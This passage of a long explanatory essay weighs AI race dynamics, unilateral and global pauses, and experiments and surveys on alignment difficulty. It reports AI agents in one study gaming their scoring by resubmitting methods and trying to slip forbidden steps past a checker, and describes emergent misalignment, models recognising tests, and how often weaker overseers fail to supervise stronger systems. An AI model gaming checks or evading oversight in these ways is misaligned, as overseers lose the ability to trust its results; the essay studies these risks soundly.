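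An invented example shows how developers can race even when they fear a catastrophe. Coming first is worth 1, every developer loses 1,000 in a catastrophe, and any launch has a 20% chance of causing one. A developer that is certain a rival will launch expects to lose 200 whether or not it comes first, so it may as well come first. A catastrophe ten times as bad would not change its decision. But if waiting creates even a 1% chance that the rival also waits, it reduces the developer's expected loss by 2, and the developer gives up only 1. Fear fails to stop this race only because each developer believes that its restraint would have practically no influence on the others.

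Advocates of racing often describe the situation between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Suppose a country values racing alone at 4, mutual restraint at 3, a race between both at 2, and holding back alone at 1. It should then always race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes and rejects this view, arguing that advocates overestimate the benefits of winning, that racing sacrifices safety for speed, and that it makes opponents more likely to race.

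If the danger lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2.5, the dilemma disappears, and each country prefers to match the other's choice to race or hold back. With these invented figures, a country should hold back if it thinks its opponent is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

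Such arguments persuade only governments that believe in the danger. A president who thinks a slowdown would let China win still sees the first set of payoffs. Evidence about alignment difficulty that convinces both governments can therefore make an agreement possible, as well as show whether one is worth having.

### How reliable restraint has to be

The illustrative table of easy, middling and hard worlds left out the risk that a developer who waits will lose the race. With probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% for those worlds, alignment-first scored 0.755 and the partly safe route 0.700. Suppose that if restraint fails, a less careful rival launches with a 0.80 chance of success in the easy world, 0.20 in the middling one and 0.01 in the hard one, for an average of 0.462 under the same probabilities. If restraint holds with probability h, alignment-first scores 0.755 × h + 0.462 × (1 − h),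 which is better than 0.700 only if h is above about 81%.

| Probability of easy / middling / hard world | Reliability needed to beat capability-first | Reliability needed to beat the partly safe route |
|---|---|---|
| 60% / 35% / 5% | 61% | alignment-first is worse even if restraint is certain to hold |
| 50% / 30% / 20% | 47% | 81% |
| 20% / 20% / 60% | 19% | 41% |

People who expect alignment to be very hard can rationally support a much less reliable agreement than people who expect it to be fairly easy, because they already expect an early launch to fail and so lose little if the agreement breaks down.

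The 81% also assumes that rivals can't overtake a developer on the partly safe route. This favors that route, because it is slower than capability-first. If a less careful developer can overtake it too, alignment-first needs to be only 81% as likely to hold as the partly safe route is to stay ahead. For example, if a partly safe developer has a 70% chance of staying ahead, alignment-first needs about a 57% chance of holding.

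The result also depends on how badly the rival would do. If safety work done during the pause helped the rival do as well as an ordinary capability-first developer, restraint would need only a 65% chance of holding. Publishing safety research during a pause can therefore limit the damage if the pause collapses.

An 81% chance that restraint holds is harder to achieve over a longer period. If restraint is equally likely to fail each year, reaching 81% requires a yearly failure rate of at most about 4% over five years, 2% over ten, and 0.8% over the 25 years that MIRI's plan for enhanced researchers might need.

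### Plans for different amounts of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research sorts plans by how much governments and companies are willing to do, and gives each plan a different amount of time for safety work.

| Plan | Who makes the time for safety | Time available |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments, through strong international cooperation | about 10 years of slow, controlled progress with heavy spending on safety |
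| B | The United States government | 1 to 3 years |
| C | The leading company, by using up its lead | 2 to 9 months |
| D | A small team in a company that does little else about the risk | less than in Plan C, with limited computing power |

A fifth plan, E, is for a situation with even less political will. Greenblatt's estimate of a 7% existential risk from misalignment, quoted earlier, assumes the conditions of Plan A.

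In the earlier example of automated research with human checking, developers needed a pause of 1.8 years. Plan A easily allows that, and Plan B allows it if the government secures most of the time it hopes for. Under Plan C, a company would have a lead of only a few months, so it would have to skip much of the human checking and quickly hand the research over to AI, a handover Greenblatt expects to be "janky".

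Even a lead of two months may be optimistic. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) describes Anthropic as racing to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. In the race model with public information, the level of safety the leader can maintain and still win is proportional to its lead, so a company that hoped for a nine-month lead and got one month could maintain only a ninth of the safety it had planned for.

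CA23 also gives reasons in favour of the strategy. It is one of very few fully worked-out plans for lasting safety, and it might be the best one if the risk of misalignment turned out to be negligible. Commercial success gives Anthropic influence over policy, and the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Most of these benefits do not depend on a long lead, so they would be reasons for a careful company to stay close to the frontier even if it never got to use Plan C.

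Greenblatt's Plan A is a temporary slowdown, so it has to hold for a shorter time than MIRI's ban, which has no fixed end. Researchers could also study more capable systems as development continued, and each government could promise its citizens that the benefits would arrive within their lifetimes. But developers in a slowdown keep approaching the point where a system could take power, so they have to recognise that point before they reach it. A ten-year slowdown might also be too short if alignment is hard.

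To compare a ten-year slowdown with a 25-year stop, suppose again that the worlds have probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. Suppose also that, in the hard world, the slowdown has a 20% chance of success and the stop has a 45% chance, the same as assumed for alignment-first.

| Yearly chance that restraint fails | Ten-year slowdown | 25-year stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| 2% | 0.66 | 0.64 |

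The stop is slightly better if it is very reliable. Otherwise, the slowdown is better. Both score below the partly safe route, whose score of 0.700 again assumes no rival can overtake it. Someone who thought alignment much harder would favour the longer stop at both failure rates.

### Whether one company should stop alone

In autumn 2026 Scott Alexander, the blogger who reviewed MIRI's book, started a dispute about what people should do if there is no agreement. His essay *Against SURA* criticises a position he calls "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". According to the definition Mowshowitz quotes, its supporters think that companies that take alignment seriously must stop regardless of what their competitors do, that employees who take it seriously should quit even if they work on safety or for the best company, and that countries should heavily restrict AI even if others continue.

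Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. The label covers several of the plans in *AI 2040* (2026), published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. He calls everything else Plan C, so his letters do not match Greenblatt's. He thinks that Plan A probably won't happen, and that in a large share of the futures where humanity survives, it muddles through with Plan C. If the most careful companies have closed by then, the less careful ones will build superintelligence without them.

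Mowshowitz considers this Alexander's strongest point and accepts it for the world as a whole. He denies that it settles what a particular person should do, since some people can work for a pause while others prepare for its failure. He also thinks Alexander is attacking a position few people hold in full. In his view, people who leave laboratories and publicly explain why obviously help the case for a pause, and milder forms of the strategy may even improve the fallback.

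The two also disagree about morality. Mowshowitz thinks anyone who helps build something that might kill everyone needs an extremely good reason, and that "someone else would do it anyway" is not good enough. He accepts that weighing the harms and benefits might justify it, but wants the people doing it to admit that it is wrong by ordinary standards.

Much of the dispute depends on how well the fallback, Plan C, would work. Alexander puts the overall chance of doom at 25% and thinks a really good version of Plan C would have at least a 90% chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, finds it extremely implausible that one side would solve alignment with a lead of 6 to 12 months.

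Suppose a global pause has a 10% chance of happening and would lead to a good outcome 93% of the time, as Greenblatt's estimate for coordinated action suggests. Suppose also that if the careful companies stop alone, the chance of a good outcome without a pause falls by a fifth. If that chance was 75%, stopping alone is worthwhile only if it raises the probability of a global pause from 10% to more than 51%. If it was 30%, the probability has to rise only to about 18%. A few companies stopping is unlikely to make a global pause five times as likely, but it might nearly double a small chance.

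In *Contra Scott on SURA*, the Ethereum founder Vitalik Buterin (2026) objects to the fallback on principle. He summarises it as a plan in which careful companies race to widen their lead, pause together just before AI becomes really dangerous, work on making one system safe, and release it at the last moment before the others catch up. He thinks this is functionally the same as the cruder plan of American entrepreneurs who openly want their side to win, because supporters of both plans start from the belief that powerful AI is dangerous and that they are the good guys.

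Buterin argues against Alexander using Alexander's own distinction between symmetric weapons, such as violence, which work equally well for good and bad people, and asymmetric ones, such as logical debate, which work better for people who are right. A race to superintelligence is symmetric because any laboratory can persuade itself that it is the careful one. In the race model, every team that reasons this way adds to the danger.

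*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he wants a bargain too. His first choice is a global pause, and his second is an agreement among the most careful companies. But he does not think that people who fail to get a bargain should press the better side to surrender. He argues that people who hate war don't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army, and that people who want a world without nuclear weapons seldom want one country to disarm while its enemies keep theirs.

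Pace answers with other comparisons. In one, drug cartels in Mexico are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Once the government has stopped the cartels, it should arrest the citizens too. In another, a company is building a doomsday device, and the safety-minded company next door starts to build its own because its staff are more upstanding.

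The right comparison depends on how much safer the careful company is. In the illustrative figures, an ordinary capability-first developer does better than the less careful rival by 0.15 in the easy world, 0.20 in the middling one and 0.01 in the hard one. Alexander's comparisons suit the first two, where it matters a great deal who wins. In the hard world both developers almost certainly kill everyone, so Pace's comparison with two doomsday devices fits better. Alexander and Pace probably differ more in their forecasts than in their values, since both would prefer that nobody raced.

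Countries face the same question. Habryka thinks a government should be willing to risk war to stop a foreign laboratory from building superintelligence. Alexander replied that such considerations apply only in the small fraction of possible futures where the United States government takes alignment very seriously and China does not.

Companies also have options other than racing or closing down. The alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause in which one frontier laboratory stops its capability research, invites others to join, and resumes training if they do not. Its staff would keep their jobs and move to work on alignment and products during the pause. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition that suits everyone. It could then adapt the definition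 as others joined.

This avoids most of Alexander's objection, because the company still exists if the pause fails. But it shortens the company's lead, and if that lead is less than a month, even a short pause could eliminate it. Anthropic is doing a limited version of this by postponing its next training run by at least six weeks. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research continues during the delay, which will recover part of the lost time.

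Irving argues that having companies promise to pause only if others do would be no easier than having one pause first, because each company would have to decide from ambiguous evidence whether its rivals had really stopped, and companies seldom act on such evidence. A laboratory that pauses first gives the others something definite to respond to.

Companies have also made conditional promises in the opposite direction. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, notes that OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 to say it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards. If every laboratory had such a clause, the least careful one could lower the standard for all of them. Amodei proposes putting the requirements into law because he does not think voluntary measures can secure widespread compliance. A national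 law would relieve companies of pressure from domestic rivals but not from foreign ones.

### Safety research that speeds up the race

Alignment research can make a race more dangerous, as the RLHF example suggested. The race model helps separate the good effects from the bad. Suppose that each unit of safety lowers a team's score by k units instead of one. If teams know nobody's capability, including their own, they then choose a safety level of μ ÷ (k × e × n). Research that halves k therefore doubles the level of safety they choose, up to the maximum of 1.

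But many alignment methods also make systems more useful, and weaker teams can copy them. If this brings the teams closer in capability, μ falls. A method that halves both μ and the cost of precautions does not change the risk of disaster. Methods that help people inspect or test a system without making it more useful are less likely to lower μ.

Success at alignment could also increase enmity. An AI system that nobody can control is dangerous to everyone, including the country that builds it, but one that reliably obeys its makers would give them enormous power over their rivals. Those rivals would then have more reason to win the race themselves. In the model, doubling enmity halves safety. Like gradual disempowerment, this problem is a greater risk under limited alignment than under full value alignment. Agreements to share the benefits and control of such a system would reduce the problem,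 but rivals would have to trust them before the race was over.

Alignment research is still worth doing, because no route except a permanent stop can succeed without it. But its side effects are a reason to choose some projects over others and to be careful about publishing methods that mainly make models more capable.

### Starting again after a pause

Bostrom lists the build-up of unused computing power among the ways a pause could backfire. Suppose the world's stock of chips able to train frontier models doubles every year. After three years without training, a developer could use eight times as many chips in its first new run, and after ten years about 1,000 times as many. Capability might then rise in one jump instead of in steps, and people would have no chance to learn from the systems in between. A pause that stops training but not chip production could therefore make the first critical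 try more dangerous.

One remedy is to stop making chips that can train new frontier models. Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* describes a proposal that more than two dozen researchers published in October 2026 for a "hardwired" pause of about ten years. Factories would switch to "inference-only" chips, which run existing models efficiently but cannot perform some of the operations that training requires. William Fithian, Wesley Holliday and their co-authors think governments could enforce the change because a few companies have near-monopolies over much of the chip supply chain. The chips could also be built to run only approved models.

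The proposal would keep the stock of training chips from growing while letting people continue to use AI. Rodriguez argues that today's models alone could transform science and medicine, and that people have barely begun to use them. But the proposal would not remove the training chips already in data centres or stop researchers from finding more efficient methods. If better methods allowed the old chips to train a dangerous system, the pause would fail as Yudkowsky predicted, unless governments also controlled those chips.

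Some opponents of a pause fear that AI development would never restart. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that progress is driven by steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment. He or she argues that investment depends on momentum and investors are easily frightened away, so a pause would probably bring an "AI winter", a long period of little funding in which progress came only from the slow improvement of chips. wolajacy considers never building superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk.

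Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks a very long stop is unlikely, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares worrying about such a stop to being on fire and not wanting to be put out for fear of never getting warm again. She also finds it strange to trust the present generation with the decision so much more than later ones, though she admits she may be missing something. In her view, stopping too much does far less harm than stopping too little.

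A badly designed pause could cause an AI winter or a buildup of unused computing power, but it probably wouldn't cause severe forms of both. Chips will keep piling up only if somebody still expects to use them, and if investors leave, nobody will pay for huge numbers of idle chips.

wolajacy's account of investment also supports a delay better than it supports a permanent end. Suppose developers need 1,000 times more computing power per dollar, and chips improve twofold every two years. They would have it in 20 years without any growth in investment. Other technologies have had long slumps, though. Several Western countries built very few nuclear reactors for decades after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, although electricity remained as useful as ever. China kept building them, which suggests that a technology is more likely to move than to disappear. For a pause in AI,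 that would be a worse result than a winter.

Grace does not need to be certain that development would resume after a pause. Losing superintelligence permanently could be an existential catastrophe. But even if a permanent stop counts as a total loss, a pause that would raise the chance of success from 75% to 93% is worthwhile on the impersonal view as long as the chance that it never ends is below 19%. If the chance of success without a pause is only 30%, that limit rises to 68%.

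People now alive have much more to fear from a long halt in AI development, because those who died before it ended would never see development resume. Bostrom's timing results already favour short pauses on the person-affecting view, so anyone who holds that view has reason to worry that a pause will not end on time. They could ask for a fixed date or a clear test for resuming development, but allowing a government to resume on a fixed date, whether or not it is ready, gives up some of the safety the pause was meant to provide.

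## What experiments and expert surveys show about alignment difficulty

A government that wanted a clear test for ending a pause would need some way to tell how hard alignment is, but nobody can measure that directly. Researchers can study how easily faults arise in existing models and how easily those faults can be repaired, and they can ask experts what they expect. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 produced both encouraging and worrying results, but most would probably have turned out much the same whether alignment is easy or hard.

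### Automated repair of known faults

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten faults that people already know how to measure, including deception, agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs, inventing facts, seeking power and exploiting loopholes in a task. For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours to retrain a small open model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, ran it for about 30 minutes on one chip, got a score and tried again. The rules barred agents from training the small model to copy a stronger one.

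On each of three to five tests, a method is measured by the share of the gap between the original model and a perfect result that it closes. Its score is the geometric mean of these shares, so a method that closes 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scores zero, rather than the 53% an ordinary average would give. This stops an agent from winning with a trick that works on only one test. When Chen and colleagues had agents improve their results on a single test, the gains did not generalise.

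When the agents had to satisfy several tests, they reduced all ten faults. For each fault, the model retrained with the leading method also did better than the original on a test the agents had never seen, and selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When an automated auditor tried to provoke bad behaviour in conversation, the retrained models did better than the originals on almost every fault.

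Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the faults, giving them up to eight hours each. The best automated method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours, and an agent cost about $4 an hour compared with $150 for a researcher. The agents had an advantage because they could learn from their results and try again, while the researchers submitted one untested idea. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. Even if all 150 methods were equally good, noise would put the top score about 2.6 standard deviations above its true value.

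A partly safe route needs people to use one model to align a stronger one, and a further experiment comes closer to testing this. Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best solution used only about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on an audit of all ten faults, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and the two models were almost equal in general ability, at 156 and 158 on a common index. The experiment therefore shows little about what happens when the gap in ability is large.

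Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 submitted methods for cheating. In two thirds of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. A few agents tried to get forbidden steps past the system that checked their work. None of the methods in the main results came from cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents made little effort to avoid detection, and that one that optimized harder for its score could do more harm.

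The agents succeeded because they had tests to measure their progress, and they could not improve a model's score on a fault that nobody has a test for. A fault that appears only during days of independent work would take too long to test hundreds of times, so Chen and colleagues think progress on alignment may fall behind progress in capability, where feedback is easier to get. The researchers also did not check whether the repairs survive heavy training on other tasks, and Hubinger worries most about training on long real-world tasks.

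### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on bad advice about one subject can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects, which researchers call "emergent misalignment". They have observed this after fine-tuning models (giving finished models extra training on a special subject) on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations about extreme sports.

*Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) looks for a common cause of misalignment in fine-tuned models. It compares each model's internal activity during good and bad answers to find a pattern associated with misalignment, then identifies the attention heads (small components that pass information between words) that matter most for the bad behaviour. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were in the same places in every fine-tuned model. That overlap would be very unlikely by chance,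 but models that start from the same original may share important heads for other reasons.

This is bad news for developers who train models on large amounts of data that nobody has fully checked, because errors in one subject could damage behaviour everywhere. But it also suggests that developers may need to look for the damage in only a few places. Earlier researchers found similar patterns in separately fine-tuned models, and could change the models' behaviour by manipulating them. The effects of good training may spread in the same way as those of bad training, which would help to explain why 2,400 examples had such a wide effect in the experiment with Opus 4.8, although Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

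In all these experiments, researchers caused the fault on purpose. They showed that a small amount of bad data can have broad effects, but not how often this happens in ordinary training.

### Consistent and scattered errors

MIRI's argument is about systems that persistently pursue a wrong goal, so it matters whether more capable models make consistent or scattered errors. Statisticians call consistent error bias, as when an archer's arrows all land a foot to the left of the target, and scattered error variance, as when the arrows land all around it.

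In one experiment in *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), researchers trained models of several sizes to imitate a program that searches for the best value of a mathematical function. Larger models made smaller errors, but over longer sequences of steps, the extra size reduced bias much more than variance. To use invented numbers, suppose a small model has an error of 10 (8 from bias and 2 from variance) and a large one has an error of 2.5 (1 from bias and 1.5 from variance). The large model has less of both, but variance makes up 60% of its error, compared with 20% for the small model.

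If the same is true of much more capable systems, their failures will look more like accidents than plots. That would favour partial safeguards, since a majority vote among several copies of a system removes most scattered errors but none of the errors they all share. But low bias in this experiment means that a model follows its training target closely, so a system trained on the wrong target would pursue it more steadily as it grew. Imitating a search program is also very different from running a company or a laboratory, where scattered errors could still do great damage.

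### How far a result should move beliefs

Bayes' rule shows how much an experiment should change someone's beliefs. They multiply the probability they gave each world by the chance of seeing the observed result in that world, then divide by the total so that the probabilities again add up to 100%.

The table applies the rule to the success of Chen and colleagues' agents, with starting probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The chances in the second row are invented. They are high in all three worlds because people could probably repair well-known faults in small models even if aligning a superintelligence were nearly impossible.

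| | Easy world | Middling world | Hard world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief before the experiment | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Chance of this result in that world | 95% | 85% | 70% |
| The two multiplied | 47.5% | 25.5% | 14% |
| Belief afterwards (divided by the total, 87%) | 55% | 29% | 16% |

With these beliefs, alignment-first still scores higher than the partly safe route in the illustrative table of routes, but its lead shrinks from 0.055 to 0.035. Four independent results of the same strength would put the partly safe route ahead. Repeating the experiment on other models would not produce independent results. If alignment is hard, the original and the repeats would all succeed because the tests cover only faults people have already noticed.

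Emergent misalignment is evidence that alignment is harder. Suppose researchers had a 50% chance of finding it in an easy world, 70% in a middling one and 80% in a hard one. Someone who takes both results into account ends with probabilities of 45%, 34% and 21%, close to where they started. People who cite only the encouraging result, or only the alarming one, can therefore change their beliefs far more than the combined evidence supports.

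An experiment would be much more informative if it rarely succeeded in a hard world. If the chances of success were 95%, 50% and, in the hard world, 10%, success would lower the probability of a hard world from 20% to 3% and make the partly safe route clearly the best. For this, researchers might have to show that a model stays honest in work its supervisors cannot check. They can simulate this by having non-experts supervise a model while experts withhold the correct answers, but only with models that the experts can still judge.

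### From weaker systems to stronger ones

In Chen and colleagues' main experiments, the agents were far more capable than the models they repaired. People supervising a superintelligence would be far less capable than the system they oversee. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats supervision as a game between unequal players and rates them using the system used in chess. A chess player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about one point in eleven games.

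With the same gap in general ability between the supervisor and the system it supervises, the estimated chance that supervision succeeds is 51.7% in a debate, 13.5% in Mafia (a party game about finding hidden enemies), 10.0% in a search for flaws hidden in computer code, and 9.4% in a war game. The chances fall further when the supervised system is stronger, even at the same gap. These are games, so the percentages are not forecasts for real laboratories. The difference between debate and the other three suggests that the choice of method matters a great deal, and that success with one method on today's models does not guarantee success later.

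Abilities can also appear suddenly. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models became sharply better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, instead of improving gradually as they grew. Researchers disagree about how unpredictable such jumps are. This ability depended on how people used the model, so an earlier test could have missed an ability the model already had.

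The usual reply is that difficulty should show up gradually, even if some abilities appear suddenly. If each generation of models took one and a half times as much safety work as the one before, the fifth generation after today's would take nearly eight times as much as today's, and developers would notice the trend long before then. Christiano's hope of learning from early failures depends on difficulty showing up in roughly this gradual way. If the work per generation hardly grew over a long period, that would be evidence against a steep rise.

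So far, there is little evidence for a flat trend. The repairs that Chen and colleagues tested worked for the same ten faults in models up to 4.7 times as large, which is a narrow range. The reply also works better for some faults than for others. Developers can track a tendency to flatter users from one generation to the next because it already exists in a mild form, but a fault that requires an ability weak models lack, such as recognising a test, has no early form to track. Chen and colleagues rejected any repair that made their larger models more likely to notice they were being tested.

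They also propose testing the reply directly by training a system to predict the new faults of each past generation of models using only information from the generation before. If it predicted them well, difficulty would have been rising in a way people could foresee. If it kept missing serious faults, success with present models would be much weaker evidence.

### What AI researchers expect

*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published by AI Impacts in September 2026, reports the largest and longest-running survey of AI researchers. In December 2024, AI Impacts asked them how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026).

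Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports a median answer of 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and a mean of 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high answers. A government that wanted to give every respondent equal weight in an expected-value calculation should use the mean, since the median doesn't reflect how high those answers are.

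The researchers disagreed on policy. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 29% the present pace and 34% a slower one. Support for a much slower pace rose from 5% to 9%. 72% wanted more safety research, which is useful whichever approach is chosen.

AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and only about 10% replied. Of those who replied, 51% saw a risk of at least 10%. If researchers with that view were twice as likely to reply as the others, their true share would be 34%, and if they were half as likely, it would be 68%. The response rate alone is not enough to tell which figure is closer to the truth. The researchers who ran the survey think their sample probably includes too few people from the leading companies, which now publish less at these venues.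 In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the researcher who leads the survey argues that critics have underestimated its methods, perhaps partly because earlier reports described them too briefly.

Question wording matters at least as much as selection. In the 2023 round, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on how AI Impacts worded the question. In the latest round, the median researcher gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but the date was 2098 when the question was about automating every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers should be much closer together.

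How a survey defines catastrophe can change its results even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds and counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. The experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of risk more than a 10% chance of reaching that level within five years if nothing changed. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these figures are not comparable to estimates of the chance of human extinction.

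Readers can also mistake what a percentage measures. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a panel of experts who regularly answer questions about AI. The average member expected 23% of the panel to say, by 2030, that events most closely matched a scenario of rapid progress. The institute first reported this figure as the probability of that scenario, then corrected it after a critic pointed out the mistake. An expert who is almost sure that most members will choose a slower scenario can still expect 23% to choose the rapid one.

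### Why experts disagree

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. Field asked how far they agreed with nine statements and did not report a typical P(doom), an informal name for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. Two thirds were academics, about a sixth worked in industry, and about a tenth were safety researchers, mostly from one fellowship in Cambridge.

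The answers fell into two clusters. Respondents in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to agree that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch off a system that misbehaved, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Respondents in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that people might not be able to control, expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself, and wanted a slower approach to AGI. But the clusters overlap, since 77% of all respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% thought people overstate those risks.

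Field found that 63% of respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence", a basic idea in alignment research, or knew only the name. It is the theory that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. Of the respondents who knew the research on supervising stronger systems, 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

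Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from rejecting the arguments, but the data also fit the opposite explanation, that people who are already worried go on to study the subject. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was also weak, at −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers. Field also had each respondent read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about advanced technology and one an ordinary news article. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance, and a few minutes of reading is a poor test of what real familiarity would do.

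The Forecasting Research Institute tried a much longer exchange in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, chosen because they disagreed strongly. The worried participants were all experts in relevant fields, and most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%.

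Neither side persuaded the other. The journalist Dylan Matthews concluded that unequal information could not explain the dispute, because if it did, so much contact with opposing arguments would have changed people's beliefs more. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), the peer-reviewed version, presents the work as a study of the method's limits. The institute chose participants who strongly disagreed, so they were probably harder to persuade than most people, and a group of 22 cannot represent experts or forecasters in general.

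Bayes' rule helps explain why so little changed. To go from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it was not. In the worked example, the result was only 1.36 times as likely in an easy world as in a hard one. It would take about 18 independent results of that strength, all in the same direction, to move someone from one estimate to the other. Two people can therefore interpret each experiment correctly and still disagree by a factor of a hundred.

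### Estimates by individuals

Named researchers disagree as widely as the two groups did. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists guesses that run from 0% for Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, through about 50% for Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

Several new estimates of extinction risk became public in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Irving put the risk at about 50% without giving a time frame. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments do not regulate AI and developers do not coordinate a slowdown. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could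 Kill Humans and Explain Their Case* (2026), Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate", but he also said that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

These numbers cover different periods, so they are hard to compare. The table converts those with a stated period to a yearly risk, assuming for simplicity that the risk is the same every year.

| Estimate | Equivalent yearly risk |
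|---|---|
| Sceptics in the 2023 dispute: 0.12% by 2100 | 0.002% |
| Worried group in the 2023 dispute: 20% by 2100 | 0.3% |
| Hinton, and Hubinger's lower limit: 10% within ten years | 1% |
| Williams: 70% within three years, on his conditions | 33% |

By this measure, Hubinger's risk estimate is more than three times that of the group the institute recruited for its concern about AI risk. Three years of progress in AI may explain some of the difference. Some may also arise because people expect most of the danger soon, which would make a constant yearly risk the wrong assumption. Hinton's two figures are compatible, because a risk of 1% a year adds up to about 50% over 66 years.

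Small changes in wording can distort such estimates as they spread. Hubinger wrote of extinction "within the next decade", but a summary at the top of the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) changed this to "this decade", which more than doubles the implied yearly risk. Some warnings give no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes Christiano as seeing a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take that to mean 2% and another 30%.

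Public estimates also come from people who chose to speak. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports on filmed interviews with 12 current and former employees of the leading laboratories. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade Research, the non-profit that made the films, says the group is not representative. It found interviewees through its own contacts, and safety staff are over-represented.

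Estimates can agree and still be wrong. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that 241 language models from 33 developers gave a median answer of 10.0% to AI Impacts' question, with nine tenths of the answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. Human researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 100%. The models learned from much of the same text, so their answers together may count for little more than a single opinion. The same may be true, to a lesser degree, of people who work in the same few laboratories and read the same essays.

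### Forecasts without a track record

Weather forecasters learn from thousands of past forecasts, but nobody has a record of predicting human extinction, and waiting will not provide one soon. At a yearly risk of 0.3%, the worried group in the 2023 dispute would expect humanity to survive any ten years with a probability of 97%, and the sceptics would be nearly certain of it. Ten safe years would therefore be little evidence for either side.

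Shorter-term forecasts can at least show who understands the pace of AI. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, an unsigned summary of an earlier contest run by the same institute, reports that superforecasters gave only a 9.7% chance to AI test results that later occurred. Domain experts also underestimated progress. That counts somewhat against the sceptics, but about one in ten events that good forecasters give such odds should still happen. Predicting test scores is also a different skill from predicting whether people will keep control of advanced AI.

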